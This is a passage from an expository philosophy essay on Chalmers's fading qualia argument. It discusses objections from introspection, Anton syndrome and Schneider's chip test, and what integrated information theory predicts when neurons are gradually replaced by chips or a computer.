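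Chalmers replies by asking what in the patient's head could make up the new belief. The remaining neurons are firing exactly as they did when Dave was enjoying the game. Searle cannot say that the chips hold the belief, because he introduced them as parts that contribute nothing to the mind. The belief would have to come from an effect of mixing neurons with silicon that doesn't show up in the brain's processing, or from something outside the brain. Chalmers thinks a change of material might conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue, but turning "Nice basketball game" into the thought that one is trapped in a horror film is a much bigger change.

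Chalmers's reply to Searle's story succeeds even if what a group of neurons contributes to a person's thoughts depends on what surrounds it, as a defender of Searle could argue. The firing that helps Dave think about basketball might amount to a different thought once half his brain is silicon, but there is no reason to expect that thought to be a true and well-formed one about going blind. Similarly, if someone deletes half the words in a sports report, the remaining words are unlikely to describe the deletion accurately.

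The reply shows that Joe lacks the true belief, but it doesn't settle whether he has the false one. Chalmers's claim that he does assumes that how the brain functions determines what a person judges. Someone could instead hold that beliefs about experience partly consist of experience. When Dave attends to his headache and thinks "it feels like this", the headache itself may be part of his thought. Joe's version of the thought would then contain a twinge and be true. He would still be wrong to believe that his headache is severe and that it would justify leaving the game early, because he feels only a twinge.

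### Patients who deny that they are blind

Neurologists have described patients who seem to be as wrong about their own experience as Joe would be. In Anton syndrome, a rare condition, people who have gone blind insist that they can see. It usually follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, most often from strokes. The patients' eyes still work, but they cannot count a doctor's fingers and they walk into furniture. When asked about their surroundings, they may confidently describe things that are not there. They often explain their mistakes by saying that the room is dark or that they need new glasses. Many are also confused or forgetful, but some reason well about other subjects.

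Chalmers replies that patients who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational. Once illness has damaged the way someone forms beliefs, they might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. Chalmers's premise concerns only people whose reasoning is sound, as Joe's is. Joe's conversation is sensible, his beliefs fit together and he has no psychiatric disorder.

Mogensen argues that if surgeons replace Joe's visual neurons first, Joe may be blind without knowing it, much like someone with Anton syndrome. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why it should be much harder to accept that Joe's unnoticed blindness is possible than that Anton syndrome is real.

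The patients differ from Joe partly because they ignore evidence. A woman who says she can see and then walks into a door has a reason to change her mind, and so does a man whose family tells him he described the wrong room. Joe gets no such evidence. He doesn't walk into doors, he catches a ball thrown to him, and everyone agrees with his description of the uniforms. This supports Chalmers's claim that the patients are irrational and Joe is not.

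The patients may also have some visual experience. Chalmers says only that they probably have none. One explanation is that they mistake vivid mental images for sight. If so, they are right that they are having something like a visual experience but wrong about where it comes from. Another explanation is that the parts of the brain that monitor vision have lost contact with the damaged areas. In that case the patients are wrong about whether they see, which shows that a human brain can produce a sincere belief in sight without any sight.

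Anton syndrome is therefore not a counterexample to the premise as Chalmers words it, but it makes the wording more important. If a patient reasoned well about everything except their vision, Chalmers could not call them irrational merely for being wrong about their experience. That would reduce the premise to the tautology that people who are not wrong about their experience are not wrong about it.

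### Whether Joe's introspection is working

Block presses this point in his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. As Mogensen reports it, Block says that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience give completely wrong results. Chalmers says that these processes work as well as Dave's because Joe and Dave are functional isomorphs. Block objects that this begs the question, since anyone who doubts that function determines experience will also doubt that it determines whether introspection works properly.

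*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) uses an example to show how an error like Joe's could arise. A man looks at a red tree through a device that turns all the red light green, and he judges that the tree is green. His error is unsurprising, even though his eyes and brain are working perfectly. Joe's introspection might be misled in the same way. If the chips in his visual areas produce no experience of red but send on the signals that usually accompany one, he will judge that he sees red.

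This is a problem for every way of completing Chalmers's premise. It needs a condition that excludes people whose introspection has gone wrong.

- If "gone wrong" means "gives wrong answers", the premise is trivially true and does not apply to Joe.
- If it means "works differently from Dave's", the premise applies to Joe, but it assumes that a system that works as Dave's does will be right about its experience, which is what Block doubts.
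- If it means "operates in conditions unlike those in which people have found it reliable", Joe falls outside the premise again, because nobody has ever tried to introspect with half a brain of silicon.

Chalmers needs the reading on which it is enough for a system to work as Dave's does, and a reason for that reading that would persuade someone like Block. Schwitzgebel quotes Block's remark that familiar cases provide "no precedent for such massive unreliability". But no familiar case involves neuron replacement, so both sides should expect this lack of precedent.

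Mogensen agrees that Chalmers has not said clearly enough how much access people have to their experiences, or why. But he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. One possible repair is to argue that the tree example works only because a device can fit between the tree and the eye. A headache does not seem to be at any distance from the person who has it, so there may be nowhere to put a device. Whether this is true depends on what introspection is.

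### Who should believe Joe

Schwitzgebel and his former student David Billy Udell argue that, whatever introspection is, the replacement story fails to persuade its intended audience. They first raised this "audience problem" against a test of machine consciousness that the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed. Schwitzgebel (2022) applies it to Joe's case in an earlier post, also called *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*.

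The argument is meant for people who suspect that silicon feels nothing even when it does everything neurons do. They already think that Robot may have no headache when it says its head is throbbing. Yet the argument depends on their finding it incredible that Joe could be wrong about his headache, so they need a reason to trust Joe's word over Robot's. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither of two views of introspection gives them one.

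According to *containment* views, a genuine introspective judgment has the experience as a part, so it cannot be wrong about that experience. A sceptic who accepts this will say that Robot has no experience for its judgment to contain, so it is not introspecting and must be doing something else that produces the same words. But then Joe may be doing that too, at least when he talks about the parts of his experience that have faded. According to *fallibilist* views, introspection is a process that gathers information about a separate mental state and can get it wrong. A sceptic who accepts this can say that Robot introspects mistakenly, and that Joe may make the same mistake.

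| Reader's view | Robot's report of a headache | Joe's report of a headache |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon can be conscious | Accurate | Accurate, but the reader did not need the argument |
| Silicon may feel nothing, and introspection contains the experience | Perhaps not introspection | Perhaps not introspection |
| Silicon may feel nothing, and introspection is fallible | Perhaps a mistake | Perhaps a mistake |

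Schwitzgebel illustrates the fallibilist view with a deliberately crude model. One part of the brain introspects by querying other parts, and surgeons use chips to replace the part that normally produces the feeling of thirst. The chips give the same output as the neurons would have, so the person concludes, after careful reflection, that they are as thirsty as ever. Schwitzgebel doubts that real introspection is this simple, but he argues that the person would reach the same conclusion in a more realistic model.

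If the surgeons replace the introspecting part instead, he says, introspection may not be happening at all. Schwitzgebel's 2024 post adds that the experience might change without the person having a concept or memory suited to registering the change. He compares this to blinking and then seeing a very slightly different shade of maroon. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because Joe has separate concepts of a twinge and a throbbing headache, whereas people lack separate concepts for neighbouring maroons.

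The small size of each step does not help Chalmers either, since a person may find a slow change harder to notice than a fast one. It would help him if experience faded very early in the series, while the brain was still nearly all neurons, but Schwitzgebel sees no reason to assume this. Everyone trusts Dave at one end of the series, and the sceptic distrusts Robot at the other. One could extend the trust down the series or the distrust up it, and Schwitzgebel thinks nothing in the story favours either choice.

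One reply is that Chalmers's argument does not depend on trusting Joe's report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that silicon can be conscious. Joe is certain to report a throbbing headache either way, so his report is no evidence, and the reader should still say 50 percent. Chalmers can accept this. His point is that anyone who thinks silicon feels nothing must accept that someone like Joe could be conscious and yet hopelessly wrong about himself. A reader who had not noticed that commitment might now think it less likely that silicon feels nothing.

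The containment view also removes only part of the strangeness. Even if Joe is not really introspecting, he is still a conscious and intelligent man who tries as hard as he can to find out how his head feels and cannot.

But the sceptic has already accepted something very similar, that Robot forms detailed judgments about a headache that does not exist. Chalmers finds this tolerable because nobody is there to be wrong. That is a real difference between Robot and Joe, but the same pattern of signals leads both of them, and Dave, to say that their heads are throbbing. If the pattern can occur with no headache, it is not much more surprising that it can occur with a mild one. The argument should therefore have some influence on a reader with no settled opinion about Robot, but very little on one who has already decided that Robot is a zombie.

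### Schneider's chip test

Schneider (2016), in a reply to Schwitzgebel, hopes that introspection can settle the matter in practice, and imagines a patient in 2045 who wants to upgrade an ageing brain. The patient stays awake while surgeons use a chip to replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness, such as part of the visual field. If the patient loses that part of their experience, they will probably notice, which suggests that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers try for years and patients always report a loss, perhaps that kind of material cannot support consciousness, but if patients report no loss, it can.

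*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a later version of the test from Schneider's 2019 book, in which the person temporarily suppresses activity in one brain region, relies on the chip and introspects. A report of lost experience proves little, because the surgeons might have wired a good chip badly. A report that nothing has changed is supposed to be strong evidence that the chip supports experience.

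Schneider cautions that a successful test would show only that the material can support experience in the right setting, since an AI built from the same chips might still lack the organization that consciousness requires. She also thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that real brain chips will be functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace, because they might be faster or cruder. Her patients, unlike Joe, could therefore notice a difference and say so.

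This makes the test look more informative than it is. If a patient reports a blank patch on the left, the chip has evidently failed to send the rest of the brain the signals it needs. A badly made neuron could fail in the same way, so the report does not show that silicon is the wrong material. If engineers then improve the chip until patients report no blank patch, they have shown that it sends the right signals, which someone who doubts that silicon can feel anything may have granted from the start. In both cases the report is evidence of how well the chip sends signals, but the doubt was about whether sending the right signals is enough for experience. The button in Moravec's procedure has the same weakness.

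Repeated success in the test would count against the view that experience affects the brain in ways that ordinary physics leaves out. If that view were true, a chip that copies only a neuron's ordinary physics should malfunction. Most people who doubt that silicon can be conscious do not hold this view.

Schneider considers a "sham qualia chip", which would make a patient believe that they were still having an experience they had lost. She answers that systematically fooling someone about their own vision would take a great deal of extra work. Engineers would try to make a genuine replacement first and turn to a sham only if that failed. Because the sham would be deliberate, people would know about it. She adds, half joking, that the exception would be a zombie dictatorship that wanted to secretly eliminate conscious life, and she proposes a worldwide ban on such chips.

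Schneider's answer works for a chip designed as a trick, but Schwitzgebel replies that a chip can be a sham without anyone intending to deceive. If silicon feels nothing, every chip that perfectly copies a neuron's inputs and outputs is a sham, even though its engineers were trying to build a genuine replacement. He seems to be right, because Schneider assumes that engineers would know which chips were genuine, but they would need a test to find out, and the test she offers is the chip test itself.

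Udell and Schwitzgebel still regard her proposals as progress, because some theorists could use them, perhaps together with other tests. Someone who trusts the reports of people with brain chips might reasonably want to hear from a few patients before having the surgery. They would learn whether the chips work, which is the main question for someone who already believes that working chips are enough.

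### Whether anyone could still trust their own introspection

Chalmers warns that anyone who accepts dancing qualia cannot rule out that their own qualia are dancing now. This warning also suggests a defence of the premise about Joe. If Joe can be wrong about a headache while thinking clearly about it, perhaps Dave can too.

An opponent can answer that a method may be reliable in normal conditions and fail in strange ones. The man who looked at the red tree through the device was wrong about its colour, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt the colour of the trees outside their window. The opponent will say that in a living brain, the neurons that produce a headache also produce the judgment that one's head hurts, so the two occur together. On this view, surgeons separate them by putting in chips, but Dave has no chips, so he can go on trusting his judgments about his own experience.

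This answer is hard to reconcile with the fact that people know their heads hurt without knowing anything about what is inside their skulls. Suppose Dave learned tomorrow that surgeons had secretly replaced half his neurons a year ago. An opponent who believes in fading would have to tell him that his headaches may have been mild ever since, including the one that kept him in bed last week. Dave would find this absurd, and the opponent would probably find it just as absurd if told the same about their own headaches.

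However, Robot would also call it absurd, so the reaction cannot be evidence that the opponent is wrong. A defender of the containment view can add that Dave's knowledge of his headache includes the headache itself, while Robot's judgment does not. On this view, Dave is in a better position than Robot, even though he could not prove it to anyone.

The defence therefore shows that denying the premise is uncomfortable, but not that the premise is true, because people's knowledge of their own experience may depend on conditions they cannot check by introspection. Most people already accept that their knowledge of the outside world depends on such conditions.

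### Schwitzgebel's treatment in 2026

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that the replacement argument fails for two reasons. First, he says gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of case where people should expect introspective reports to fail, because the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not experience continues. Second, he draws on Cao's doubts about whether anything but another biological neuron could do everything a neuron does.

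The version he criticizes is weaker than Chalmers's, because it assumes that the patient is still conscious after noting that he goes on reporting normal experiences. It omits Joe and the claim that a conscious, rational person could not be so badly wrong about his own experience. Pointing out that the reports are guaranteed fully answers someone who treats them as proof, but it only partly answers Chalmers, who accepts that the reports would be the same and argues from how strange Joe would have to be. The 2022 and 2024 posts address that argument more directly.

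Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness probably does not depend on the fine details of human neurons, but he prefers to support this with what he calls a Copernican argument, which does not rely on reports from people with half-replaced brains. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and most astrobiologists think that complex life has evolved elsewhere. Some alien species may talk, cooperate and plan as well as humans do, with bodies that work very differently. It would be remarkable luck if humans were conscious and none of those species were.

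This may be a better reason than Joe's case for thinking that experience can occur in more than one material, but it is much less useful to someone considering an upload. As Schwitzgebel points out, evolution might always produce living bodies that share some crucial feature that silicon chips lack. Even if chips can support some kind of consciousness, Dave could not infer from the existence of conscious aliens whether a silicon copy of his brain would have his headache.

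## What integrated information theory predicts as neurons are replaced

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, whether a silicon copy of Dave's brain would have his headache depends on the hardware. If a conventional computer takes over the work of his neurons, the theory implies that his experience disappears during the replacement. If every neuron gets its own chip, the outcome depends on what happens inside the chips. Dave's behaviour is the same in every case and does not affect the theory's prediction.

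### How the theory finds a conscious system

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with five features they think every experience must have. An experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each feature.

Integrated information theory describes physical things entirely by their *cause-effect power*, the ability to affect something and be affected in turn. To measure the cause-effect power of a group of neurons, an experimenter would put the group into each of its possible states and record how likely each next state was. The theory works from the resulting table of probabilities, which contains no information about what the neurons are made of or what they are for.

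The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of units, such as neurons, and treat everything outside the set as fixed background.
2. Find the earlier state and the later state of the set to which its present state is most strongly tied.
3. Divide the set into parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and measure how much this weakens those ties. Do this for every possible division and find the one that makes the least difference, relative to the number of connections it could sever. The loss across that division is the set's *system integrated information*, or φs.
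4. Compare the set with every other set that shares units with it. The set with the highest φs is a *complex*, and only a complex is conscious.
5. List the causes and effects that the complex's units have within it, singly and in combination, and how these overlap. This structure is the experience. Adding up the integrated information of everything in it gives Φ, the quantity of experience.

A division can cut the signals running in just one direction. A unit that sends signals to the rest of the set but receives none back therefore cannot belong to a complex with it, because cutting the missing return signals changes nothing and so φs is zero.

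### A network of two units

Suppose unit A copies the last state of unit B with 80 percent reliability, and B copies the last state of A with 90 percent reliability. If both are on now, the probability that both will be on at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The average probability over all four possible present states is only 0.25, so the present state makes this outcome much more likely.

If *p* is the probability with the connections intact and *q* is the probability after a cut, the integrated information lost is

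φ = *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*)

A unit that receives noise is on half the time, which gives these results:

| Signals cut | *q* | φ | φ per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| From A to B | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

Cutting the less reliable connection makes the least difference, so φs is 0.49. The same calculation for the previous state gives the same value here. When the two values differ, φs is the smaller one. Neither unit affects itself, so each has a φs of zero on its own, and the pair is the complex.

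A and B each have a cause and an effect within the pair. The value of the weaker one, whether cause or effect, is 0.54 for both A and B, and each adds that amount to Φ. A's cause and effect both concern B being on. Under the theory, this overlap is a relation, which adds another 0.54. The same applies to B. The pair has no joint cause or effect beyond these, so Φ is 4 × 0.54, or about 2.2.

φs determines which units form a complex, while Φ measures how much experience the complex has, and the two can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues calculate that a ring of six units, each copying its neighbour, has a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Six units in a more richly connected lattice have a Φ of 6,747.

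Step 4 is the requirement of *exclusion*. In one example, a network of three units has a φs of 0.13, but two of the units have a φs of 0.17 by themselves. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is outside it. The three-unit set is also integrated, but according to the theory it has no experience of its own, because it overlaps with the more integrated pair.

The formula for φs is still changing. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, add the requirement that a system have alternative states available to it, so they cap φs at a measure of how undetermined the system's next and previous states are. In the two-unit network this measure is −log₂(0.72), or 0.47, which lowers φs slightly. If both units copied perfectly, the revision would lower the pair's φs from 2 under the 2022 formula to zero.

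### A small network and the computer that simulates it

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a network of simple on-off units and to a basic computer that simulates it exactly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, describes the four-unit network and the 117-unit computer in detail. Four of the computer's registers hold the simulated states, and other registers hold the rules for updating them. A selector circuit uses the rules to find the next states, and a clock determines when they enter the registers. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the network.

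| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| φs of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for four units | No more than 6 in each complex |

The computer simulates the network's sequence of states. But according to the theory, the computer as a whole has no experience and consists of 24 separate complexes that each have almost none.

To test whether this depended on what the computer was simulating, the researchers replaced the simulated network with a different four-unit network, one that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells from their neighbours. The new network had a very different cause-effect structure, but the computer still broke into small, simple complexes. Reprogramming changes what the computer's registers hold but not its connections, so signals still pass through a few central components. These bottlenecks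 keep the computer from forming a large complex. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of the same design could simulate any system and would break up in the same way. Treating groups of components as single units doesn't recover the simulated network either, because the groups that the theory allows don't match its parts.

This result is strong, but it covers only one tiny computer. Nobody can calculate φs exactly for a machine large enough to simulate a brain, so extending the result to such a machine relies on the similarity of the designs. The revised formula also complicates the comparison. If the original four-unit network is fully deterministic, as its endlessly repeating sequence of states suggests, its φs is now zero too, at least at the level of its individual units. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with noisy units, as Marshall and colleagues propose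 to do.

The theory's supporters also have a more intuitive reason to expect this result. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point out that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. They think that consciousness, like mass, is a causal property of a physical system, and that a computer does not acquire it by describing a system that has it. The comparison explains their view but gives little independent support for it, because a functionalist would compare consciousness to arithmetic instead, and a simulated calculator really does add.

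Tononi and Koch accept that the computer's transistors have real causes and effects, so one can ask whether they form a complex. Tononi and Koch suspect that the transistors would form many tiny complexes, because each transistor connects to only a few others and the circuits probably have their greatest cause-effect power at the very short timescale of the computer's clock.

### Where the theory contradicts Chalmers

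Two systems can do the same thing and have different experiences without violating organizational invariance. Albantakis and colleagues describe three coin counters, each with three on-off units, that open a gate after eight coins and pass through the same cycle of eight overall states. One counter has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. The third is not a single complex, because one of its units affects the other two but neither affects it.

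Chalmers can accept this result. The units affect one another by different rules in each counter, so the counters have different internal functional organizations, as the two clerks and the dial do in the doorbell example.

Findlay and colleagues' computer challenges Chalmers's principle more directly. Like the single clerk's card, it keeps a separate record of each unit, so it preserves the organization as he defines it. But according to IIT, the experience is lost because the computer's physical connections are different.

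The same disagreement arises over the last stage of Chalmers's series of tiny people, in which one person keeps the state of every neuron on paper. Tononi and Koch consider a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose moving head reads and writes symbols on a long tape. They place its cause-effect power in the head, which follows one instruction at a time. By the same reasoning, the cause-effect power in the example would belong to the person with the pencil, who has their own experiences, and the marks on paper would not have Dave's headache.

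### Replacement with a shared computer

Tononi and Koch predict that a complete simulation of a brain on a digital computer would experience next to nothing. Any prediction about a patient whose brain is part neurons and part computer is an inference from the theory.

When surgeons replace a neuron, that neuron is no longer part of the network. Albantakis and colleagues show how much one unit can matter, using a network of five units that form a complex with a Φ of 10.79. If one unit is off, Φ rises slightly, and the unit still belongs to the complex because it could have been on. If the unit can never turn on, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ falls to 3.31.

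Unlike a disabled unit, the computer in Dave's head responds to its neighbours, but that may not be enough for it to take the neuron's place in the complex. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a part of the brain can exchange signals with the conscious part and still remain outside it. Their example is the loops that run from the cortex through deeper structures and back, which are essential for many abilities but do not appear to contribute directly to experience. Dividing the brain across such a loop destroys much less integrated information than dividing the dense network in the cortex, so a set of units that includes the loop has less integrated information than the cortical network alone.

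A computer with a few central circuits is probably in the same position. Its signals would influence which experiences Dave's remaining neurons produce, but the computer would be part of the background. If such a computer replaced B in the two-unit network, A would receive the same signals as before. But A has no effect on itself, so it would no longer belong to a conscious system unless it formed a new complex with some part of the computer.

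As surgeons enlarge the simulated region, Dave's main complex should therefore lose the neurons in that region. Which experiences he loses depends on where the surgeons begin. Tononi and Koch conclude that a person would stop experiencing colour if their colour neurons kept firing but could no longer affect the rest of the cortex. If the surgeons began with the same area in Dave, he would presumably see the basketball players in something like shades of grey. He would still praise the yellow uniforms, because the computer would send the rest of his brain the signals that the colour neurons would have sent.

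### Replacement with one chip per neuron

Under IIT, consciousness doesn't require living cells. Tononi and Koch write that *neuromorphic* hardware, whose physical circuits are modelled on the brain's, might one day approach human consciousness, provided it does not rely on software running on a digital computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise argues that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people.

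This seems to favour chip-for-neuron replacement, which preserves the brain's wiring. However, version 4.0 of the theory also sets a condition on the units. A neuron consists of many molecules, and a chip of many transistors. Such a group counts as one unit of a larger complex only if it is internally integrated, with a higher φs than any smaller set of its parts. Albantakis and colleagues impose this condition because a whole could otherwise gain cause-effect power from units that have none as units.

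They do not apply the condition to Dave's chips, but its consequences are fairly clear. If signals travel only one way through a chip, from its input transducers to its output transducers, its φs is zero and it cannot be a unit, however well it imitates a neuron. A chip built as a miniature digital computer would probably fail the condition too, for the same reasons as the 117-unit computer. Its parts could then belong to Dave's complex only as much smaller units, which is unlikely because they are sparsely connected.

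To pass, a chip would need the following:

- Every part of it must affect the rest and be affected by them, so a clock that ignores the other circuits could not be part of the unit.
- No group of parts inside it can be more tightly integrated than the whole chip.
- Under the revised formula, the chip must leave more than one next state open to itself. This might happen even if its transistors are nearly deterministic, because many different arrangements of them can count as the same state of the chip.

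A chip that passes this test may still not be a unit of the complex, because the theory chooses the unit size that gives the whole complex the highest φs. The complex must therefore also score higher with whole chips as its units than with smaller parts. Mayner and colleagues show how sensitive this choice can be, using two noisy units that come on together with a small probability *p* when both are off. For every value of *p* between 0 and 0.5, the pair is internally integrated enough to qualify as one larger unit, but the larger unit has a higher φs than the two small ones only when *p* is above 0.096. An earlier analysis with the 2022 formula had favoured the larger unit at 0.05.

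Living neurons have to meet the same conditions. Tononi and Koch think neurons are probably the relevant units in people, but acknowledge that nobody can yet do the full calculation for a realistic system. An engineer therefore has no measured value to aim for.

If suitable chips existed, the theory would lead to the same conclusion that Chalmers reaches. Tononi and Koch accept that different physical systems can have the same experience if they differ only in small details that make no causal difference at the level of the complex's units. If neuron-sized units gave the highest φs throughout the series, and each chip had the same effects as the neuron it replaced, the cause-effect structure would never change and Robot would have Dave's headache. So two chips could have identical inputs and outputs while one preserved Dave's experience and the other removed part of it.

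Tononi and Koch suggest testing the theory by connecting a neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain and checking whether the person's experience changes only when the circuit joins the main complex. A report of a new experience would be interesting. But if the circuit replaced neurons and sent exactly the same signals, the person would report no change whether or not it joined the main complex, as with Schneider's chip test.

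### An illustration with 100 neurons

"Fading" could refer to several different changes in a complex. The example below helps distinguish them, using made-up numbers that do not come from a brain or from IIT's formulas.

Suppose that Dave's main complex has 100 neurons. Fifty are for vision, including 10 for colour. Forty are for hearing and his headache. The other 10 link the two groups. A shared computer takes over their work one neuron at a time, and the following rules apply:

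- All the remaining neurons together have a φs equal to the number of link neurons left, so it starts at 10.
- The remaining vision neurons have a φs of 6.5 by themselves, and the remaining hearing and headache neurons have a φs of 5.5. No other sets compete.
- The Φ of a complex is the number of pairs of neurons in it.

| Neurons replaced so far | Latest replacements | Complexes | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
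| 0 | None | One of 100 neurons | 4,950 |
| 10 | 10 colour | One of 90 | 4,005 |
| 13 | 3 link | One of 87 | 3,741 |
| 14 | 1 link | Two of 40 | 780 each |
| 20 | 6 link | Two of 40 | 780 each |
| 40 | 20 vision | One of 20 and one of 40 | 190 and 780 |
| 60 | 20 vision | One of 40 | 780 |
| 80 | 20 hearing and headache | One of 20 | 190 |
| 100 | 20 hearing and headache | None | 0 |

Over the first 10 replacements, the content of Dave's experience shrinks. He loses colour, but he can still see shapes, hear the crowd and feel his headache. Φ falls by about a fifth. His headache need not get duller, because the loss comes from the parts of the structure that involved colour.

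Experience changes abruptly at the 14th replacement, which reduces the link neurons from seven to six. The φs of the whole falls from 7, which is higher than that of either group alone, to 6, which is lower than the vision group's 6.5. The vision neurons therefore become one complex, and the hearing and headache neurons become another. No one now both sees the game and has a headache, although Dave's verbal reports still include both. The surgeon does nothing unusual at this step, and the φs of the whole falls by the same amount as at the step before.

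The next six replacements change nothing, because the remaining link neurons were already outside both complexes. They were still alive and working, but they had stopped contributing to either experience when the complex split.

The effect of replacement depends on the order in which neurons are replaced and on how they are wired. If the surgeons replaced the hearing and headache neurons first and left the links alone, Dave would lose those experiences without splitting in two. In a ring of 100 units that each copy their neighbour, replacing a single unit with a computer leaves a one-way chain with no complex, so the first replacement would end what little experience the ring had.

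In IIT, the same structure determines both what an experience is like and how much of it there is. Φ therefore cannot fall while the experience feels exactly the same, whereas Bostrom's quantity of experience can.

### Cooling the link between the hemispheres

Tononi and Koch predict a similar split in an ordinary brain, where about 200 million nerve fibres in the corpus callosum connect the two cerebral hemispheres. If someone gradually weakened this connection, for example by cooling it, one mind would at first remain aware of both sides of the visual field. At some point, according to Tononi and Koch, a minimal further reduction in traffic between the hemispheres would split that mind into two. They also describe the reverse, in which engineers connect two people's brains more and more closely until both minds disappear and a single new one replaces them.

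They made these predictions with an earlier version of the theory, which used Φ instead of φs to pick out the complex. In both versions, the whole brain's integration declines smoothly, but the change is sudden because the complex switches to a single hemisphere once the whole brain's integration falls below that hemisphere's.

IIT places the sudden end of experience at the point where one set's φs overtakes another's. This gives a reason for its location, which Chalmers complains would be arbitrary. But the theory still implies that a tiny physical change can make a large difference to experience, and Chalmers thinks fundamental laws do not work that way.

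Split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut, provide some evidence about what happens once the hemispheres are disconnected. Tononi and Koch interpret experiments on these patients as revealing a second consciousness that usually cannot speak. The experiments don't show that the change would be sudden if the connection weakened gradually. Cooling would alter the signals between the hemispheres, so researchers could look for changes in behaviour. But in Dave's case the computer keeps sending the right signals, so his behaviour would give no sign of a split.

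### Why no experience is indeterminate

IIT rules out the indeterminacy in Mogensen's account of Joe, because it ties experience to whether a set of neurons has a higher φs than every set that overlaps with it. That condition is always either met or not met. In the illustration, the whole set is a complex when its φs is 7 but not when its φs is 6.

Albantakis and colleagues specify that if several overlapping sets tie for the highest φs, none of them is the complex, and the next-best set that has no equal takes their place. Comparing φs also determines the size of the units and the length of time over which they act. The theory implies that there would be a fact about whether a particular neuron belonged to Dave's complex, even though a scientist might be unable to discover it.

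Experience can still be extremely slight. Tononi and Koch compare a very low Φ to a temperature one degree above absolute zero, where matter still contains some heat. They think that even a simple circuit with a light sensor and a memory element may have a trace of experience, as may a person in deep, dreamless sleep. Each would be a definite case of consciousness with hardly any content.

A digital upload of Dave might therefore have some experience. If it resembled Findlay and colleagues' computer, it would contain many tiny complexes, each with a trace of experience unrelated to basketball. It would still be a zombie upload in the sense that matters to Dave, because nobody in it would feel the headache it described.

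## Whether integrated information theorists can accept fading experience

Supporters of IIT say that an upload could talk exactly like a person and feel nothing. In a 2025 podcast interview with Sean Carroll, *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, Koch said that a simulation of his brain might mimic everything about him, including his accent, but would be "a deep fake". In *What Counts as Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2024), he said that no Turing test for consciousness is possible, and that a simulated brain will one day call itself conscious without being so. Albantakis and Tononi likewise conclude in *What we are is more than what we do* that computers simulating our neural activity in extraordinary detail would remain unconscious.

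These statements all concern the finished upload and do not mention a patient who is half neurons and half computer. Mainly critics have worked out what the theory implies for that patient. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, writes that gradual fading "follows directly" from Tononi and Koch's argument. The inference is fair, although the loss could come in uneven steps. But Chalmers finds Robot, the fully replaced case, much easier to accept than Joe, the intermediate one, so IIT's supporters have explicitly accepted only the easier case.

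### Cerullo's radio link

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, adapted the fading qualia argument to IIT. Chalmers's original chips would not quite work, because IIT allows that suitable chips could preserve experience. Cerullo therefore keeps only the part of each device that acts on the neighbouring cells and sends the calculations by radio to a conventional digital computer, making this a case of shared-computer replacement with the computer outside the skull.

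Cerullo writes that IIT would give this hybrid of neurons and devices zero Φ. This is too strong, because halfway through the procedure the remaining neurons still form a complex, perhaps a large one. At the end, Tononi and Koch would expect many tiny complexes in the computer, like those that Marshall and colleagues found in theirs. Cerullo also specifies that the computer runs a feed-forward algorithm, in which information never loops back. But under IIT the program's structure makes no difference, because only loops in the hardware count, and ordinary computers have some. These corrections don't answer the objection to IIT, since many tiny complexes don't have Dave's headache either.

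Cerullo makes a more serious mistake in describing the patient as aware that experience is fading but unable to act on it or report it. This is Searle's horrified patient, and IIT gives no reason to expect such a case. Losing his colour neurons would shrink Dave's experience without adding a part that represented the loss. IIT's supporters have to defend the case of Joe, who doesn't notice that his experience is fading.

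In the dancing version, Cerullo leaves the neurons in place and switches them on and off, with the computer taking over whenever they are off. If the switch controlled Dave's colour neurons, the uniforms would presumably alternate between yellow and grey. Cerullo thinks this is especially awkward for IIT, because one of its axioms is that experience is unified and the switch can interrupt that unity at any point. But the axiom says that each experience is a single whole. The theory does not contradict itself, because Dave's experience could shrink or grow with every flip and still be a whole each time.

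### The twin who sees his own brain scan

Shanahan's devices also relay signals to an external computer, which simulates both the neurons and the connections between them. His patient is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. Shanahan calls the final result Twin Tononi. The twin still lectures in favour of IIT, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious.

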